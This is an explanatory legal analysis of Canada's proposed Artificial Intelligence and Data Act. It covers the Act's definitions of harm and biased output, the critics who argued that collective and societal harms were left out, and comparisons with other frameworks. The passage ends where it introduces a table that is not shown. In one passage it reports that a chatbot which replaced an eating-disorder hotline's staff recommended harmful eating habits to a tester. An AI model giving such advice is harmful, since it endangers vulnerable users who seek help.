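# Harm and biased output in Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, and the objection that collective harm was left out

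## The bill and its definition of harm

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was a proposed Canadian federal law on artificial intelligence (AI) in the private sector. It formed Part 3 of Bill C-27, which François-Philippe Champagne, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, introduced in the House of Commons on 16 June 2022. The bill lapsed in January 2025 without becoming law.

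AIDA would have required firms to reduce the risks of "harm" and "biased output". The bill's definitions of both terms referred to an individual. Scholars and civil society groups objected that this left out harm to groups, society and democracy. Whether they were right depends first on how the bill defined "harm" and which duties and powers relied on that definition.

### From introduction to committee

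Bill C-27 was mainly a privacy bill. Charland, Savoie and van den Berg (2022) explain in *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* that the bill's first two parts revived Bill C-11, an earlier attempt to reform private-sector privacy law that died when Parliament was dissolved in August 2021. AIDA had no such predecessor, and law professor Teresa Scassa (2023) writes in *Regulating AI in Canada* that it surprised many people because the government had held no public discussion or consultation on it.

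Opposition members asked the Speaker to let the House vote separately on AIDA, which was Part 3 of the bill. The Speaker agreed in a ruling of 28 November 2022 (openparliament.ca, 2022). The only cross-reference between Part 3 and the privacy parts was a shared definition of "personal information".

Both votes took place at second reading, on 24 April 2023. Parliament of Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session* records 205 votes to 109 for the privacy parts and 203 to 112 for AIDA. The bill then went to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (the industry committee), which held 34 meetings on it between 26 September 2023 and 26 September 2024. It was still in committee when the parliamentary session ended on 6 January 2025.

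### Whom the Act would have bound

Digital Policy Alert's *Canada* (2022) reproduces AIDA as introduced. Under that text, a person was responsible for an AI system if they designed it, developed it, made it available for use or managed its operation, and did so as part of trade that crossed a provincial or national border. "Person" included partnerships, trusts and other legal entities.

The Act did not apply to federal government institutions. It also exempted any product, service or activity under the direction or control of the Minister of National Defence or the heads of two intelligence agencies. The federal cabinet could add exemptions by regulation.

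The reference to trade reflects the constitution, under which the federal government regulates commerce across borders and each province regulates business within its own. Scassa took the practical test to be whether an organisation operated for profit and had Canadian customers outside its home province or country. A firm that sold an AI system to a federal department could presumably have had duties at the design stage, while the department using it had none.

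Most duties applied only to a "high-impact system". The bill left the criteria for such systems to regulations, and everyone responsible for an AI system would have had to assess whether their system met them.

In March 2023 the government published a companion document explaining AIDA, which had no legal force but gave some indication of which systems would count as high-impact. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*, lists factors including the severity of potential harms, the scale of use and whether people could reasonably opt out. Its examples include systems that screen applicants for jobs or credit, biometric identification, online recommendation systems and autonomous driving. The government expected to need at least two years after the bill passed to write the first regulations, so no duty would have taken effect before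 2025.

### The three limbs of the definition

Subsection 5(1) of the bill gave "harm" three limbs:

- Limb (a) is "physical or psychological harm to an individual".
- Limb (b) is "damage to an individual's property".
- Limb (c) is "economic loss to an individual".

The first part of the definition covers physical or psychological injury. The companion document mentions autonomous driving and medical triage as possible sources of direct physical harm, and recommendation systems as a possible source of psychological harm. The second part covers damage to a person's property, such as a car or house. The third covers financial loss, such as the wages a job applicant loses when a screening system wrongly rejects them.

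Each part of the definition refers to an individual. The bill used "person" more broadly, to include companies and associations, and its penalty provisions set separate fines for "a person who is not an individual". An individual was therefore a human being. On that reading, a small business that lost its customers because of a faulty ranking system would have suffered no harm under the Act, though its owner might have. Damage to property that a municipality, a union or a First Nation held in its own name would not have counted as harm either.

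The definition set no minimum severity and did not require the harm to be direct. Even a trivial economic loss counted as harm. The bill dealt with seriousness in certain other sections, by adding adjectives such as "material" and "serious".

The purpose clause, like the definition of harm, focused on individuals. Paragraph 4(a) dealt with common requirements for trade in AI systems, and paragraph 4(b) aimed to prohibit conduct that may result in "serious harm to individuals or harm to their interests". "Interests" is broader than the three limbs of the definition in subsection 5(1) and could include privacy or reputation, but these are still the interests of individuals. That definition did not strictly govern the purpose clause, because it applied only within Part 1 of the Act and the purpose clause came before Part 1, but a court reading the two together would have found the same focus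 in both.

### What harm triggered

The word mattered because several duties and powers turned on it. The table gives the original provisions.

| Section | Trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Use of a high-impact system could result in harm or biased output | The person responsible must establish measures to identify, assess and mitigate the risks |
| 12 | Use of a high-impact system results, or is likely to result, in material harm | The person responsible must notify the Minister as soon as feasible |
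| 14 | The Minister has reasonable grounds to believe that a high-impact system could cause harm or biased output | The Minister may order the production of additional records about the system |
| 17 | The Minister has reasonable grounds to believe that a high-impact system creates a serious risk of imminent harm | The Minister may order those responsible to stop using it or making it available |
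| 28 | The Minister has reasonable grounds to believe that use of any AI system gives rise to a serious risk of imminent harm, and that publication is essential to prevent it | The Minister may publish information about the system without consent, but not personal or confidential business information |
| 39 | A person makes an AI system available, knowing that an individual is likely to suffer serious physical or psychological harm or substantial property damage from its use, or being reckless about that, and the harm or damage follows; or makes one available intending to defraud the public and cause substantial economic loss to an individual, and the loss follows | Criminal offence |

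Other duties depended on section 8. Firms had to monitor whether their mitigation measures worked (section 9), keep records of them (section 10) and describe them on a public website (section 11). If a risk was not one of harm or biased output, section 8 required no measures against it, so there was nothing to monitor, record or publish. A system's wide social effects might have helped to put it in the high-impact class, since the government meant to consider scale of use, but they would not have widened the list of risks that its maker had to reduce.

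The bill made it an offence to breach any of sections 6 to 12. A company could be fined up to C$10 million or 3% of its gross global revenue, whichever was greater, unless it could show due diligence.

The threshold for harm rose from section to section. Section 8 covered any harm, but notice to the Minister was required only for "material" harm, a term the bill left to regulations to define. Charland and colleagues point out that "serious harm" was also undefined. Under section 17, the Minister could order people to stop using a system only if it posed a serious risk of imminent harm. An injury that built up over years would have had trouble meeting that test, even if it clearly fell on individuals. Biased output appeared only in sections 8 and 14, so the Minister could not have used section 17 to stop a system that discriminated without causing harm as the bill defined it.

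Section 39 was in Part 2 of the Act, where the definition of harm did not apply, so the drafters listed the types of harm again with higher thresholds. Physical harm, psychological harm and property damage had to be serious or substantial, and had to occur. Economic loss counted only where there was fraud against the public and the loss fell on an individual. A company could have faced a fine of up to C$25 million or 5% of gross global revenue, whichever was greater, and an individual could have faced up to five years less a day in prison. Police and federal prosecutors would have handled these cases. According to the companion document, the Minister could not have used the Act's regulatory powers to investigate them.

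### Managing risk before the event

Of these provisions, only section 39 required that someone had already been harmed. AIDA was a form of what Scassa calls risk regulation, which aims to reduce dangers in advance rather than compensate people for harm. Firms look for dangers and reduce them, and a regulator checks that they have done so.

There are good reasons to regulate AI this way, several of which Scassa takes from the legal scholar Margot Kaminski. Someone who sues over an AI system has to prove that the system caused the loss, and much of the evidence lies in complex software and data that the firm may treat as trade secrets. Such cases are slow and expensive, and some injuries are hard to value in money. Rules on design can address a fault before it spreads and protect everyone it would have affected, without waiting for each person to discover it and complain.

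AIDA gave people harmed by AI systems no right to sue. BLG's law firm briefing, *Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2022), observed that the Act "does not create any new individual rights", and Scassa adds that neither individuals nor groups could file a complaint under it. By contrast, the privacy part of the same bill provided for both complaints to the Privacy Commissioner and a private right of action. A person harmed by an AI system would have had to rely on other law, such as negligence, contract, privacy law or a human rights complaint.

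AIDA's definition of harm helped determine which risks a firm had to look for and when the Minister could step in, whereas in a lawsuit a requirement of harm to an individual helps determine who may sue. Section 8 concerned harm that "could result" from the use of a system, so a firm could not wait for a known victim, and the individual in the definition was anyone the system might injure.

### Individual, collective and societal harm

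The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha's *Beyond the individual* (2021) offers a way to sort the harms at issue, though she was writing about European law before AIDA existed. She treats harm as a wrongful setback to an interest and separates three kinds according to whose interest is set back.

Individual harm is a setback to the interests of an identifiable person, such as a person of colour who suffers discrimination because of a biased facial recognition system. Collective harm, for Smuha, is the sum of such harms across the members of a group, as when the same system leads to discrimination against many people of colour, who may be strangers to one another. Societal harm is a setback to an interest that society holds as a whole, beyond that sum. Her examples include the use of personal data to manipulate voters. If this manipulation distorts an election, it affects even people who never received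 a targeted message.

Societal harm often appears late and comes from repeated use of a system more than from any single use. Each person's loss may be too small to notice or to justify a legal challenge, which Smuha calls the threshold problem.

AIDA's definition could cover collective harm in Smuha's sense. Suppose that a lender's AI system wrongly charges 50,000 borrowers C$40 each. Each borrower has suffered an individual economic loss, and section 8 would have required the firm to reduce the risk of such losses if the system was high-impact. According to the companion document, harm may likewise fall "broadly across groups of individuals", which makes it more severe. It is less clear whether the firm would have had to notify the Minister. Section 12 required notification only for material harm, and the bill did not specify whether many small losses could add up to one material harm,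 so the regulations would have had to settle the question.

Scassa uses "collective harm" more broadly than Smuha, to mean harm to the interests of a group or community that may be hard to trace to any one member. When a system produces racially biased results, one person may lose a job, which is an economic loss under limb (c). Scassa also counts continued poverty, alienation and disenfranchisement among the harms. The bill's definition of harm could cover these where individuals lost income or suffered psychological harm. It could not cover a community's weaker voice in public life, which is not injury, property damage or economic loss to an individual. The bias itself fell under the separate definition of biased output.

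The gap is even wider for institutions. A voter who stays home because of a fake recording of a candidate has lost no money and may feel no distress, but if enough voters do the same, the result of the election changes. The bill might have required a firm to guard against any psychological harm to the candidate, but a measure that protects her, such as quick removal of the recording at her request, may come too late to protect the vote.

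## The definition of biased output

AIDA dealt with discrimination by AI systems through a separate term, "biased output". Subsection 5(1) of the Government of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2022) defined this as output that treats an individual adversely, "directly or indirectly and without justification", on a ground prohibited by federal human rights law. The definition excluded output that reduces a group's disadvantage.

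### The kinds of output covered

The definition covered content, decisions, recommendations and predictions. The bill used the same four terms to define an AI system, so the definition covered every kind of output such a system was meant to produce. A firm could not have avoided the rule by leaving the final decision to an employee, because a ranking the employee relied on was already a recommendation. A firm would probably have had to examine its training data to judge whether biased output was likely, although skewed data was not itself biased output.

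Kim and Thomasen (2023), in *Submission to The Standing Committee on Industry and Technology on Bill C-27*, proposed adding "classification" and "categorization" to the list. They wrote for the Women's Legal Education and Action Fund (LEAF), a Canadian organisation that works for gender equality in law. They were concerned about algorithms that label people as risky or safe. Such a label is probably already a prediction or decision, and they presented the addition as making the drafters' apparent intention explicit.

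### The prohibited grounds

Section 3 of the Government of Canada's *Canadian Human Rights Act* (1985) lists thirteen prohibited grounds of discrimination: race, colour, religion, national or ethnic origin, age, disability, genetic characteristics, sex, sexual orientation, gender identity or expression, family status, marital status, and a past conviction for which the person has received a pardon or record suspension. AIDA referred to this list without copying it, so any ground that Parliament later added would normally have applied to AI systems too.

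The definition also covered combinations of grounds. Kim and Thomasen cite a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which found that commercial software for classifying faces by gender performed worst on dark-skinned women. A 2019 audit found that Amazon's software had an error rate of 31.4% on darker female faces. A firm that tested its system separately on all women and on all dark-skinned people could have underestimated the problem, because each average includes people for whom the software works well.

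### Direct and indirect differentiation

A system differentiates directly when it uses the protected characteristic itself, for example by lowering the score of everyone over 60. It differentiates indirectly when it applies a seemingly neutral criterion that disadvantages people with a protected characteristic, such as a minimum height for a job, which excludes more women than men.

Machine learning can produce indirect differentiation without anyone intending it. A system learns from past records which facts tend to accompany the result it is supposed to predict. If its developer removes race from the records, the system may still get much of the same information from postal codes, which then serve as a proxy for race.

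The definition included the word "indirectly", and the more natural reading is that it covered proxies for the listed grounds. Two documents support this reading, though neither had legal force. The companion document reproduced by AGORA explained that "indirectly" covered variables acting as proxies for prohibited grounds. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the department responsible for the bill, took a similar view in its guide to the November 2023 amendments, which gave "red-lining", the refusal of services to people in certain neighbourhoods, as an example of implicit discrimination (ISED, 2023). Kim and Thomasen doubted that the definition covered proxies. They thought it would miss discrimination by postal code, address or social network, and perhaps also a hiring tool that judged applicants by words in their résumés.

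Detecting proxies would have been harder, because a firm with no record of its customers' race or religion cannot easily check whether a postal code stands in for either. The bill left the details of risk assessment to regulations.

### Justification and the credit example

The bill did not define "without justification". According to the companion document, differentiation could be justified if it was "unavoidable in the context of real-world factors affecting a decision or recommendation". The document gave the example of income, which often correlates with race and gender but is also relevant to whether someone can repay a loan.

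Suppose a lender's system approves 60% of men and 50% of women, and the gap disappears when the lender compares men and women with the same income. The system indirectly puts women at a disadvantage, but the lender can argue that income explains the gap and matters to repayment.

Now suppose the system approves only 40% of women, and still approves them less often than men with the same income and debts. It may have learned to use a proxy for sex, such as a career break. Under the companion document, this would not have been justified if the system amplified the underlying correlation or produced unfair results for specific individuals on a prohibited ground. The lender could use income as evidence of ability to repay, but not as a proxy for sex.

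In the example, income could be relevant to a lending decision without being necessary to it. If repayment history predicted defaults almost as well as income and produced a smaller gap between men and women, the lender could have avoided some of the disadvantage by using it instead. The companion document did not specify how much accuracy a lender would have had to give up to reduce the gap, or how large a gap would need justification.

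Section 36(a) allowed, but did not require, the federal cabinet to decide by regulation what did or did not count as justification. Without such a regulation, firms would have made the first judgement when they assessed their systems, the Minister would have reviewed it when enforcing the Act, and the courts would have settled any case that reached them.

In a September 2023 brief, the Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA, 2023) asked Parliament to remove the words "without justification" and the cabinet's power to define them. It held that biased output against a member of a disadvantaged group could never be justified, and feared that companies would use "pre-approved" justifications to disguise bias.

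Removing the words "without justification" would have made the definition very broad. An ordinary lending decision based on income would have counted as biased output wherever incomes differed by race or sex. A lack of justification is also part of the usual meaning of discrimination. An archived Canadian Human Rights Commission guide, *The Canadian Human Rights Act*, explains discrimination as treating people differently or adversely "without a good reason". CCLA's objection to the cabinet's role was stronger, since the cabinet could have changed the test without a vote in Parliament. Parliament could have dealt with that by writing the test into the Act.

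### Individuals in the rule, groups in the exception

The main rule applied to output that differentiated "in relation to an individual". As with harm, the individual could be anyone the system might affect, but the output had to treat some person adversely. An image generator that nearly always shows doctors as men may reinforce a stereotype about women without treating any particular woman worse, so its pictures would probably have fallen outside the definition.

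Bias is often hard to see in a single case. A woman refused a loan cannot tell from the refusal whether the system treats women worse than men, but comparing thousands of decisions may show it. Scassa notes that some algorithmic bias is more evident in its collective impact, and that causation may be hard to prove for one person. Firms could have used group statistics to find biased output even though the definition referred to individuals.

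The exception did mention groups. It covered output whose "purpose and effect" were to prevent, reduce or eliminate disadvantages suffered by "any group of individuals", if those disadvantages were related to the prohibited grounds. A system that recommended a training programme to disabled jobseekers could have qualified, but only if the recommendation was intended to reduce their disadvantage and actually did so.

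A firm could therefore have defended a system by pointing to a group's disadvantage, while anyone objecting to one would have had to show adverse treatment of an individual. This would have made little difference for loans and jobs, since every refusal affects someone. It would have mattered more for content such as the image generator's pictures.

### Biased output compared with harm

Biased output was broader than harm in one respect, because it did not require injury or loss. If a system ranked a candidate lower because of her religion, its output would be biased even if she got the job. But biased output always required a prohibited ground, so a billing system that overcharged customers at random would cause harm without producing biased output.

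The duty to reduce risks and the Minister's power to order additional records applied to both harm and biased output. Only harm could trigger the duty to report material harm, an order to stop using a system, or the section 39 offence.

Harm and biased output often overlap. A discriminatory hiring system can cost an applicant wages, which is an economic loss. If the loss was material, the firm would have had to notify the Minister. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association wanted biased output to count as a harm in itself. That would have extended the reporting duty and the power to stop a system to cases of bias, although section 39 had its own list of harms.

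The Minister would have had other ways to act against bias. Failing to take the measures required by section 8 would have been an offence, and the cabinet could also have set up administrative penalties for such failures. If the Minister had reasonable grounds to believe that a firm had breached its duties, the Minister could have ordered an audit at the firm's expense, then ordered the firm to address "anything referred to in the audit report". This might have included major changes to a discriminatory system. It is less clear whether it could have included suspending the system, since the bill dealt with suspension separately and set a higher threshold for it.

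The offence would have been failing to take precautions, so a firm that took none could have been prosecuted before its system treated anyone unfairly. A firm that had taken proper measures would not have been guilty just because its system still produced biased output.

### Complaints and prevention

The Canadian Human Rights Act already lets people complain about discrimination in areas such as employment, services and housing, and they can receive compensation. Scassa points out that a high-impact AI system could be subject to AIDA and also give rise to a complaint under that Act. AIDA would have made firms look for bias beforehand. The companion document gave the good reason that people may never find out that an AI system has discriminated against them. For example, an applicant whom a system screens out sees only the rejection.

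Section 26 of AIDA connected the two regimes by allowing the Minister to share information with the Canadian Human Rights Commission, or a similar provincial body, if the Minister had reasonable grounds to believe that a firm had broken or was likely to break the law that body enforced.

Scassa suggested giving the Canadian Human Rights Commission a clearer and more proactive role because of its experience with human rights. The bill instead made the Minister responsible for enforcement, although the Minister's department also promotes the AI industry. The Commission would have needed more money and technical staff, but it already had experience with prevention. Its *Submission to the Human Rights Committee* (2026) explains that the Commission monitors employers' compliance with the Employment Equity Act and contributed to a human rights impact assessment for AI.

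The same submission, written after AIDA lapsed, expressed concern that Canada still had no specific legal and policy framework for AI oversight and remedies. Chief commissioner Charlotte-Anne Malischewski has called for both safeguards before harm occurs and redress afterwards. "We cannot wait to discover harms after the fact," she said, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Canadian Human Rights Commission urges government to engage diverse communities*.

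### Poverty and other unlisted grounds

The list of prohibited grounds does not include poverty. The Canadian Human Rights Commission confirms that federal human rights legislation has no ground relating to economic or social disadvantage.

Suppose a phone company's AI system requires a larger deposit from anyone who has received social assistance. If this rule disproportionately affects disabled people or single parents, it may discriminate indirectly by disability or family status, and the company would need a justification. Otherwise, the rule is not biased output, however harshly it treats poor people. The extra cost might count as economic loss and so as harm, but the definition of harm does not address whether it is fair to treat people worse because they are poor.

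Kim and Thomasen proposed to close this gap by extending the definition to "other grounds that result in greater inequality and marginalization for the affected party". They argued that AI systems can pick up unpredictable patterns in data and reinforce existing discrimination, so a fixed list would miss some of it. Under their wording, someone who objected to the use of postal codes as a proxy for race could also have relied on the resulting inequality without proving the link.

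Their redraft would have widened the grounds of discrimination but kept the phrase "without justification". It also kept "in relation to an individual", so the definition of biased output would still not have covered groups. They addressed groups in their proposed definition of harm.

The drawback of this wording was uncertainty. Lending decisions based on income usually disadvantage poorer people, so many such decisions would have depended on the undefined test of justification. Firms would also have had to predict which differences in treatment would increase marginalisation. Adding poverty to the list would have given them a clearer rule but would not have covered the unexpected patterns that worried Kim and Thomasen.

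## The objection that collective and societal harms were left out

Critics of AIDA agreed that its definitions protected only individuals, but they objected for different reasons. Some pointed to harm that shows up only in statistics about a group. Others were concerned about interests that a group holds jointly, damage to democracy, or losses that are hard to measure. A good reply to one objection may not answer the others.

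### Harm that only group figures show

Ignacio Cofone, a law professor at McGill University, told the industry committee in February 2024 that AI often harms groups in ways an individual would struggle to prove. According to openparliament.ca, he gave the example of a biased system that allocates jobs, where it is very difficult to know whether a particular person missed out because of the bias, but easier to see that the system is biased against a group. Sam Andrey, managing director of the Dais, a think tank at Toronto Metropolitan University, told the committee that harm to individuals may be "only evident when assessed at a population level".

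Suppose, for example, that 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women apply to a company. A fair system would shortlist about 200 of each, but the company's system shortlists 240 men and 160 women. If the system treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 100,000 rounds of hiring.

The women as a group have lost about 40 places. The system rejected 840 women. Assuming that a fair system would also have chosen the 160 who made the shortlist, about 800 of the 840 would have missed it anyway, so each rejected woman has roughly a 5% chance of being one of the 40 who lost a place. In a civil court, a claimant normally has to show that her claim is more likely true than not, and none of the 840 could do that on these figures alone.

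The company might be able to find the 40 by rerunning the applications with every sign of the applicant's sex removed. A rejected applicant can't do this because they have no access to the system. Even the company may not know which details served as proxies for sex.

This is a problem for lawsuits, but a weaker objection to AIDA. Forty women lost a chance of a job, and section 8 did not require a known victim, so the company could have used the group figures to identify the risk. Cofone said an individual would have difficulty proving harm under the Act, but the Act gave individuals no right to bring a claim.

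Proof would have mattered more in a prosecution under section 39, which required actual harm. It would also have mattered if Parliament had added the right to sue that Cofone proposed in his *Brief in support of witness presentation at The House of Commons* (2024).

Another witness, the journalist Erica Ifill, said the definition of harm was so "individualized" that it made the legislation toothless. Her testimony, reproduced on openparliament.ca, cited a 2019 US federal study of facial recognition, which found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified, depending on the algorithm and type of search. But each error affects an individual, and AIDA dealt with discrimination under biased output. A bigger gap in this case was that the Act did not bind federal police.

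### Interests that a group holds jointly

Kim and Thomasen made an argument that does not depend on proof, distinguishing the rights of a group's individual members from collective rights, which the group holds as a whole. Their examples include language and culture, collective privacy, the environment and union rights. They also raised Indigenous data sovereignty, the principle that Indigenous peoples should control data about their own communities.

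Suppose a company trains a speech system on recordings of an Indigenous language without the community's agreement, then sells the product. The community has lost control over how others use its language, even though the speakers may suffer no injury, property damage or loss of income. Unlike the hiring example, this case has no unknown individual victims whom better evidence could identify.

Kim and Thomasen's labour examples mix individual and collective losses. During a strike at a hotel in southern California in July 2023, an app offered shifts to replacement workers. One man signed up but refused to cross the picket line when he realised what the job was, and his account was suspended. His lost income would be an economic loss to an individual. The strikers' weaker bargaining position is harder to fit into AIDA's definition of harm, although it might eventually reduce each worker's pay.

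The US National Eating Disorders Association decided to replace its hotline staff with a chatbot soon after they voted to unionise. The staff lost their income, and an activist who tested the chatbot reported that it recommended the habits that had led to her eating disorder. AIDA's definition of harm could have covered the lost wages and the danger to callers, but it would not have covered the staff's loss of their new union.

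The best reply is that other laws already protect some of these interests, and that an AI firm is poorly placed to judge the rest. A developer with a duty to avoid harming a language community would need to know who speaks for that community and what to do if its members disagree. Kim and Thomasen accept that individual harm is sometimes easier to identify than collective harm.

These difficulties are a good reason to specify which groups and interests a law protects, perhaps in regulations written with the groups concerned, but a weaker reason to leave those interests out. Labour law may help a union after an employer installs a system, but it does not generally require the system's developer to check for harm beforehand.

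### Elections and public debate

Cofone's main example of harm to democracy was Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users, mostly without their knowledge. It worked on political campaigns that targeted advertising at particular kinds of voter. The scandal broke in 2018. Cofone argued that AIDA's definition did not recognise this kind of harm or the "diffuse and invisible" harm of misinformation that polarises voters.

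The scandal wronged individuals and may also have harmed democracy. Facebook users lost control of their personal information, which is a matter for privacy law. AIDA was also relevant to this wrong because it prohibited the use of illegally obtained personal information to develop AI systems, as The Dais and Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Submission on the Proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2023) notes.

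But a campaign could target voters in much the same way with data it had bought lawfully. This could change the result of an election without causing any harm as AIDA defined it, just as the fake recording of a candidate could. Scassa thought AIDA would presumably apply to AI systems used by political parties, with most of the duties falling on the supplier. If such a system was high-impact, the supplier would have had to look for risks of psychological harm and discrimination, but not risks to the election.

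It is disputed whether Cambridge Analytica's methods changed many votes. The answer matters for how strictly to regulate such systems, but less for how to define harm, because section 8 dealt with risks and a firm could have concluded that a particular risk was small.

A more serious difficulty is who would decide what harms democracy. AIDA made a minister, an elected politician, responsible for enforcement. A minister with broad power to act against harm to democracy could use it against an opponent's campaign or lawful speech. The independent commissioner that Andrey wanted would have reduced this danger. Parliament could also have named particular practices, such as spreading false information about how to vote, which would have left less to anyone's discretion.

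Andrey said the definition would also miss harm to the environment and collective harms to children. He was largely right about the environment, since damage to a public wetland is not damage to an individual's property. His point about children is weaker, because the definition covered physical and psychological harm to each child.

Some other harms fell outside the Act because of when they occur. At a roundtable that the Dais and the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy held in October 2023, participants raised the working conditions of content moderators and data workers abroad. The two organizations report that moderators suffer from anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder, which are harms to individuals. But much of the harm to these workers occurs while firms are building AI systems, and section 8 covered only harm from the systems' use, so adding groups to the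 definition of harm would not have brought it under the Act.

### Harms that are hard to measure

Scassa's argument about measurement would apply even to a law that protected only individuals. She draws on Margot Kaminski, who writes that risk regulation works best on quantifiable problems, such as how much of a chemical a factory may release. Applied to other problems, it can make harms that are harder to measure "invisible". Scassa saw this danger in AIDA because people usually think of physical injury, property damage and economic loss as quantifiable.

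Brenda McPhail of McMaster University made a similar criticism in committee. She described the definition as "focused strictly on individuals and quantitative forms of harm", according to openparliament.ca.

Scassa found this focus odd because Kaminski gives the difficulty of measuring harm as one reason to regulate risk in advance. Class actions over data breaches often fail in Canada because the claimants cannot prove a material loss, but a preventive law does not require that proof.

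Measurement can also affect how a government weighs harms against benefits. Kaminski warns that risk analysis may lead people to dismiss even immense harm to individuals when the collective benefits are large. The department responsible for AIDA, which also promotes the AI industry, could count investment and jobs across the whole economy as benefits, while the bill's definition of harm covered only losses to individuals.

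Still, AIDA's list of harms was less quantitative than Scassa and McPhail suggested. It included psychological harm, which is hard to measure, and Cofone called that inclusion an important step beyond older laws. AIDA's definition of biased output also did not require any loss.

Some harms to individuals still fell outside both definitions. If a store secretly scans a shopper's face, she loses some privacy even if she never finds out and suffers no distress or financial loss. Cofone also wanted the Act to recognise harm to dignity, such as the misrepresentation of minorities. These harms are hard to measure, which makes it difficult for a firm to tell whether it has reduced the risk of them and for an auditor to check. Surveys or reviews by outside experts might provide a measure, though a less certain one than a count of lost wages.

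### The government's answer

The companion document, which AGORA reproduces, describes how AIDA would protect Canadians from collective harms. The government acknowledged that AI could harm historically marginalised communities on a large scale if nobody properly assessed it for bias. It said firms would have to assess and reduce the risk of bias before making a high-impact system available. It also counted widespread harm as more severe, and gave children as an example of a group that might need specific protection.

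This largely answers the argument about proof. In the hiring example, the company would have had to test its system for bias, and the test would probably have shown the gap between men and women. The number of women affected would have made the case more serious.

The answer also covers harm to groups, but only where it comes from discrimination on a prohibited ground. It does not cover a community's control over recordings of its language, a union's bargaining power or the fairness of an election. Treating widespread harm as more severe does not help in these cases, because there may be no harm to an individual.

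The government knew that people worried about more than discrimination, since the companion document cites a finding that nearly two-thirds of respondents thought AI could harm society. Yet for systems that can influence human behaviour on a large scale, the document names only potential harms to psychological and physical health.

### Wording in other frameworks

Canada's federal government already used broader wording for its own AI systems. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019, aims to reduce risks to "clients, federal institutions and Canadian society". It applies when a department uses an automated system to make or help make an administrative decision about a client.

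The department must first complete a questionnaire. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the current version has 65 questions about risk, and the score places the system at one of four impact levels. The assessment covers the rights and health of "individuals or communities", the economic interests of individuals, entities or communities, and the sustainability of ecosystems. Systems at higher levels face stricter requirements, including more human involvement in decisions.

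Scassa, Cofone and the Dais all compared AIDA unfavourably with the Directive, but the Directive does not extend every protection to communities. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a set of draft revisions, refers to the equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy "of individuals" only. Because the Directive covers decisions about clients, it also would not normally apply to a system for manipulating voters.

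The Directive's list helps officials score a government project, whereas AIDA's definition helped determine which precautions a private firm could be fined for failing to take. Vague wording is therefore a bigger problem in AIDA. But the Directive shows that an organisation can be expected to consider communities when it assesses an AI system.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used even broader wording in its AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023. Scassa and Cofone both quote its list of who and what AI may affect, which includes individuals, groups, society, the environment and "the planet". But the framework is voluntary, so NIST did not have to define these terms precisely enough to support a penalty.

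The European Union's AI Act is a closer comparison because it binds private firms. Cofone cited a recital, or explanatory passage, from the 2021 draft that referred to harm to "public interests". The final Act, adopted in June 2024, kept the reference and added societal harm as an example. The Act's stated purposes also include protecting democracy and the rule of law.

Some of the EU AI Act's binding rules also cover harm to groups and society. The Act bans certain manipulative AI systems that cause significant harm to a person or a group. It also classes systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk, except tools that only help to organise a campaign and do not expose voters directly to their output. A scholarly note, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, explains that some organisations must assess the effects on fundamental rights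 before they use certain systems, such as those that judge creditworthiness.

But the Act does not give firms a general duty to prevent harm to society. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and most of those rights belong to individuals. It deals with elections mainly by naming a use of AI that needs regulation, which gives firms clearer guidance than a broad reference to democracy would.

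The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm briefing, reports that the EU adopted amendments in June 2026 that set new application dates for the duties on high-risk AI systems.

### The constitutional limit

Parliament had less freedom to regulate AI than these comparisons might suggest. AIDA relied mainly on the federal power over international and interprovincial trade. Scassa writes that its aim of prohibiting conduct that may cause serious harm also seems to draw on the criminal law power, although the bill applied the prohibition only within that trade.

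The government had reason to be careful about the limits of federal power. Canada's existing private-sector privacy law also rests on the trade power and faced early constitutional challenges. In 2020 the Supreme Court of Canada split over whether Parliament had the power to pass the Genetic Non-Discrimination Act.

These limits help explain which organisations AIDA covered, but not why it counted only harm to individuals. Scassa discusses the constitution at length, but attributes the focus on individuals to "a distinct ideological perspective". She infers this from the bill's wording and how the government developed it, so it is an interpretation.

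Kristen Thomasen's testimony to the committee, available on openparliament.ca, came closer to a constitutional explanation. She described a tension between criminal penalties, which should apply only above a high threshold, and the need to reduce as many AI harms as possible. This tension could explain why the bill required some harms to be serious, but not why it counted only harm to individuals, since criminal law also punishes acts such as bribery and counterfeiting that may have no identifiable victim.

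Parliament could also have kept the list of harms in section 39 narrow and used a broader definition of harm for the duty to reduce risks. Thomasen herself thought it "imperative" that the Act not overlook collective harm.

A broader definition of harm might still have caused constitutional problems in some areas. Labour relations are mostly a provincial responsibility, so a province might have challenged a federal duty to protect unions' bargaining power. Kim and Thomasen supported extending AIDA beyond the trade power to protect collective rights. Constitutional limits are a weaker reason for leaving out harm to federal elections, which Parliament already regulates.

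## What the critics' redrafts and the government's amendments would have changed

Two critics, LEAF and Ignacio Cofone, each proposed a new wording for AIDA's definition of harm. The government's November 2023 amendments would have left that definition unchanged and dealt with effects on society elsewhere in the bill.

### Two new definitions of harm

Kim and Thomasen wrote LEAF's redraft in September 2023, before the government published its amendments. They kept the three parts of the definition of harm and added to each. Physical or psychological harm and economic loss would also have counted if an "identifiable group" suffered them. Property damage would have included damage to collectively owned property, land or buildings held for a group, and public property or public spaces.

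Cofone gave the committee his redraft in February 2024, when the amendments were already public. He replaced the three limbs with tangible, intangible and dignitary harm, each "to an individual or community". His examples of tangible harm were physical harm, harm to property and economic loss. For intangible harm he listed psychological and emotional harm, and for dignitary harm, discrimination. He introduced the examples with "such as", which left room for others.

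The table applies the definitions to four effects that AIDA's own wording largely missed.

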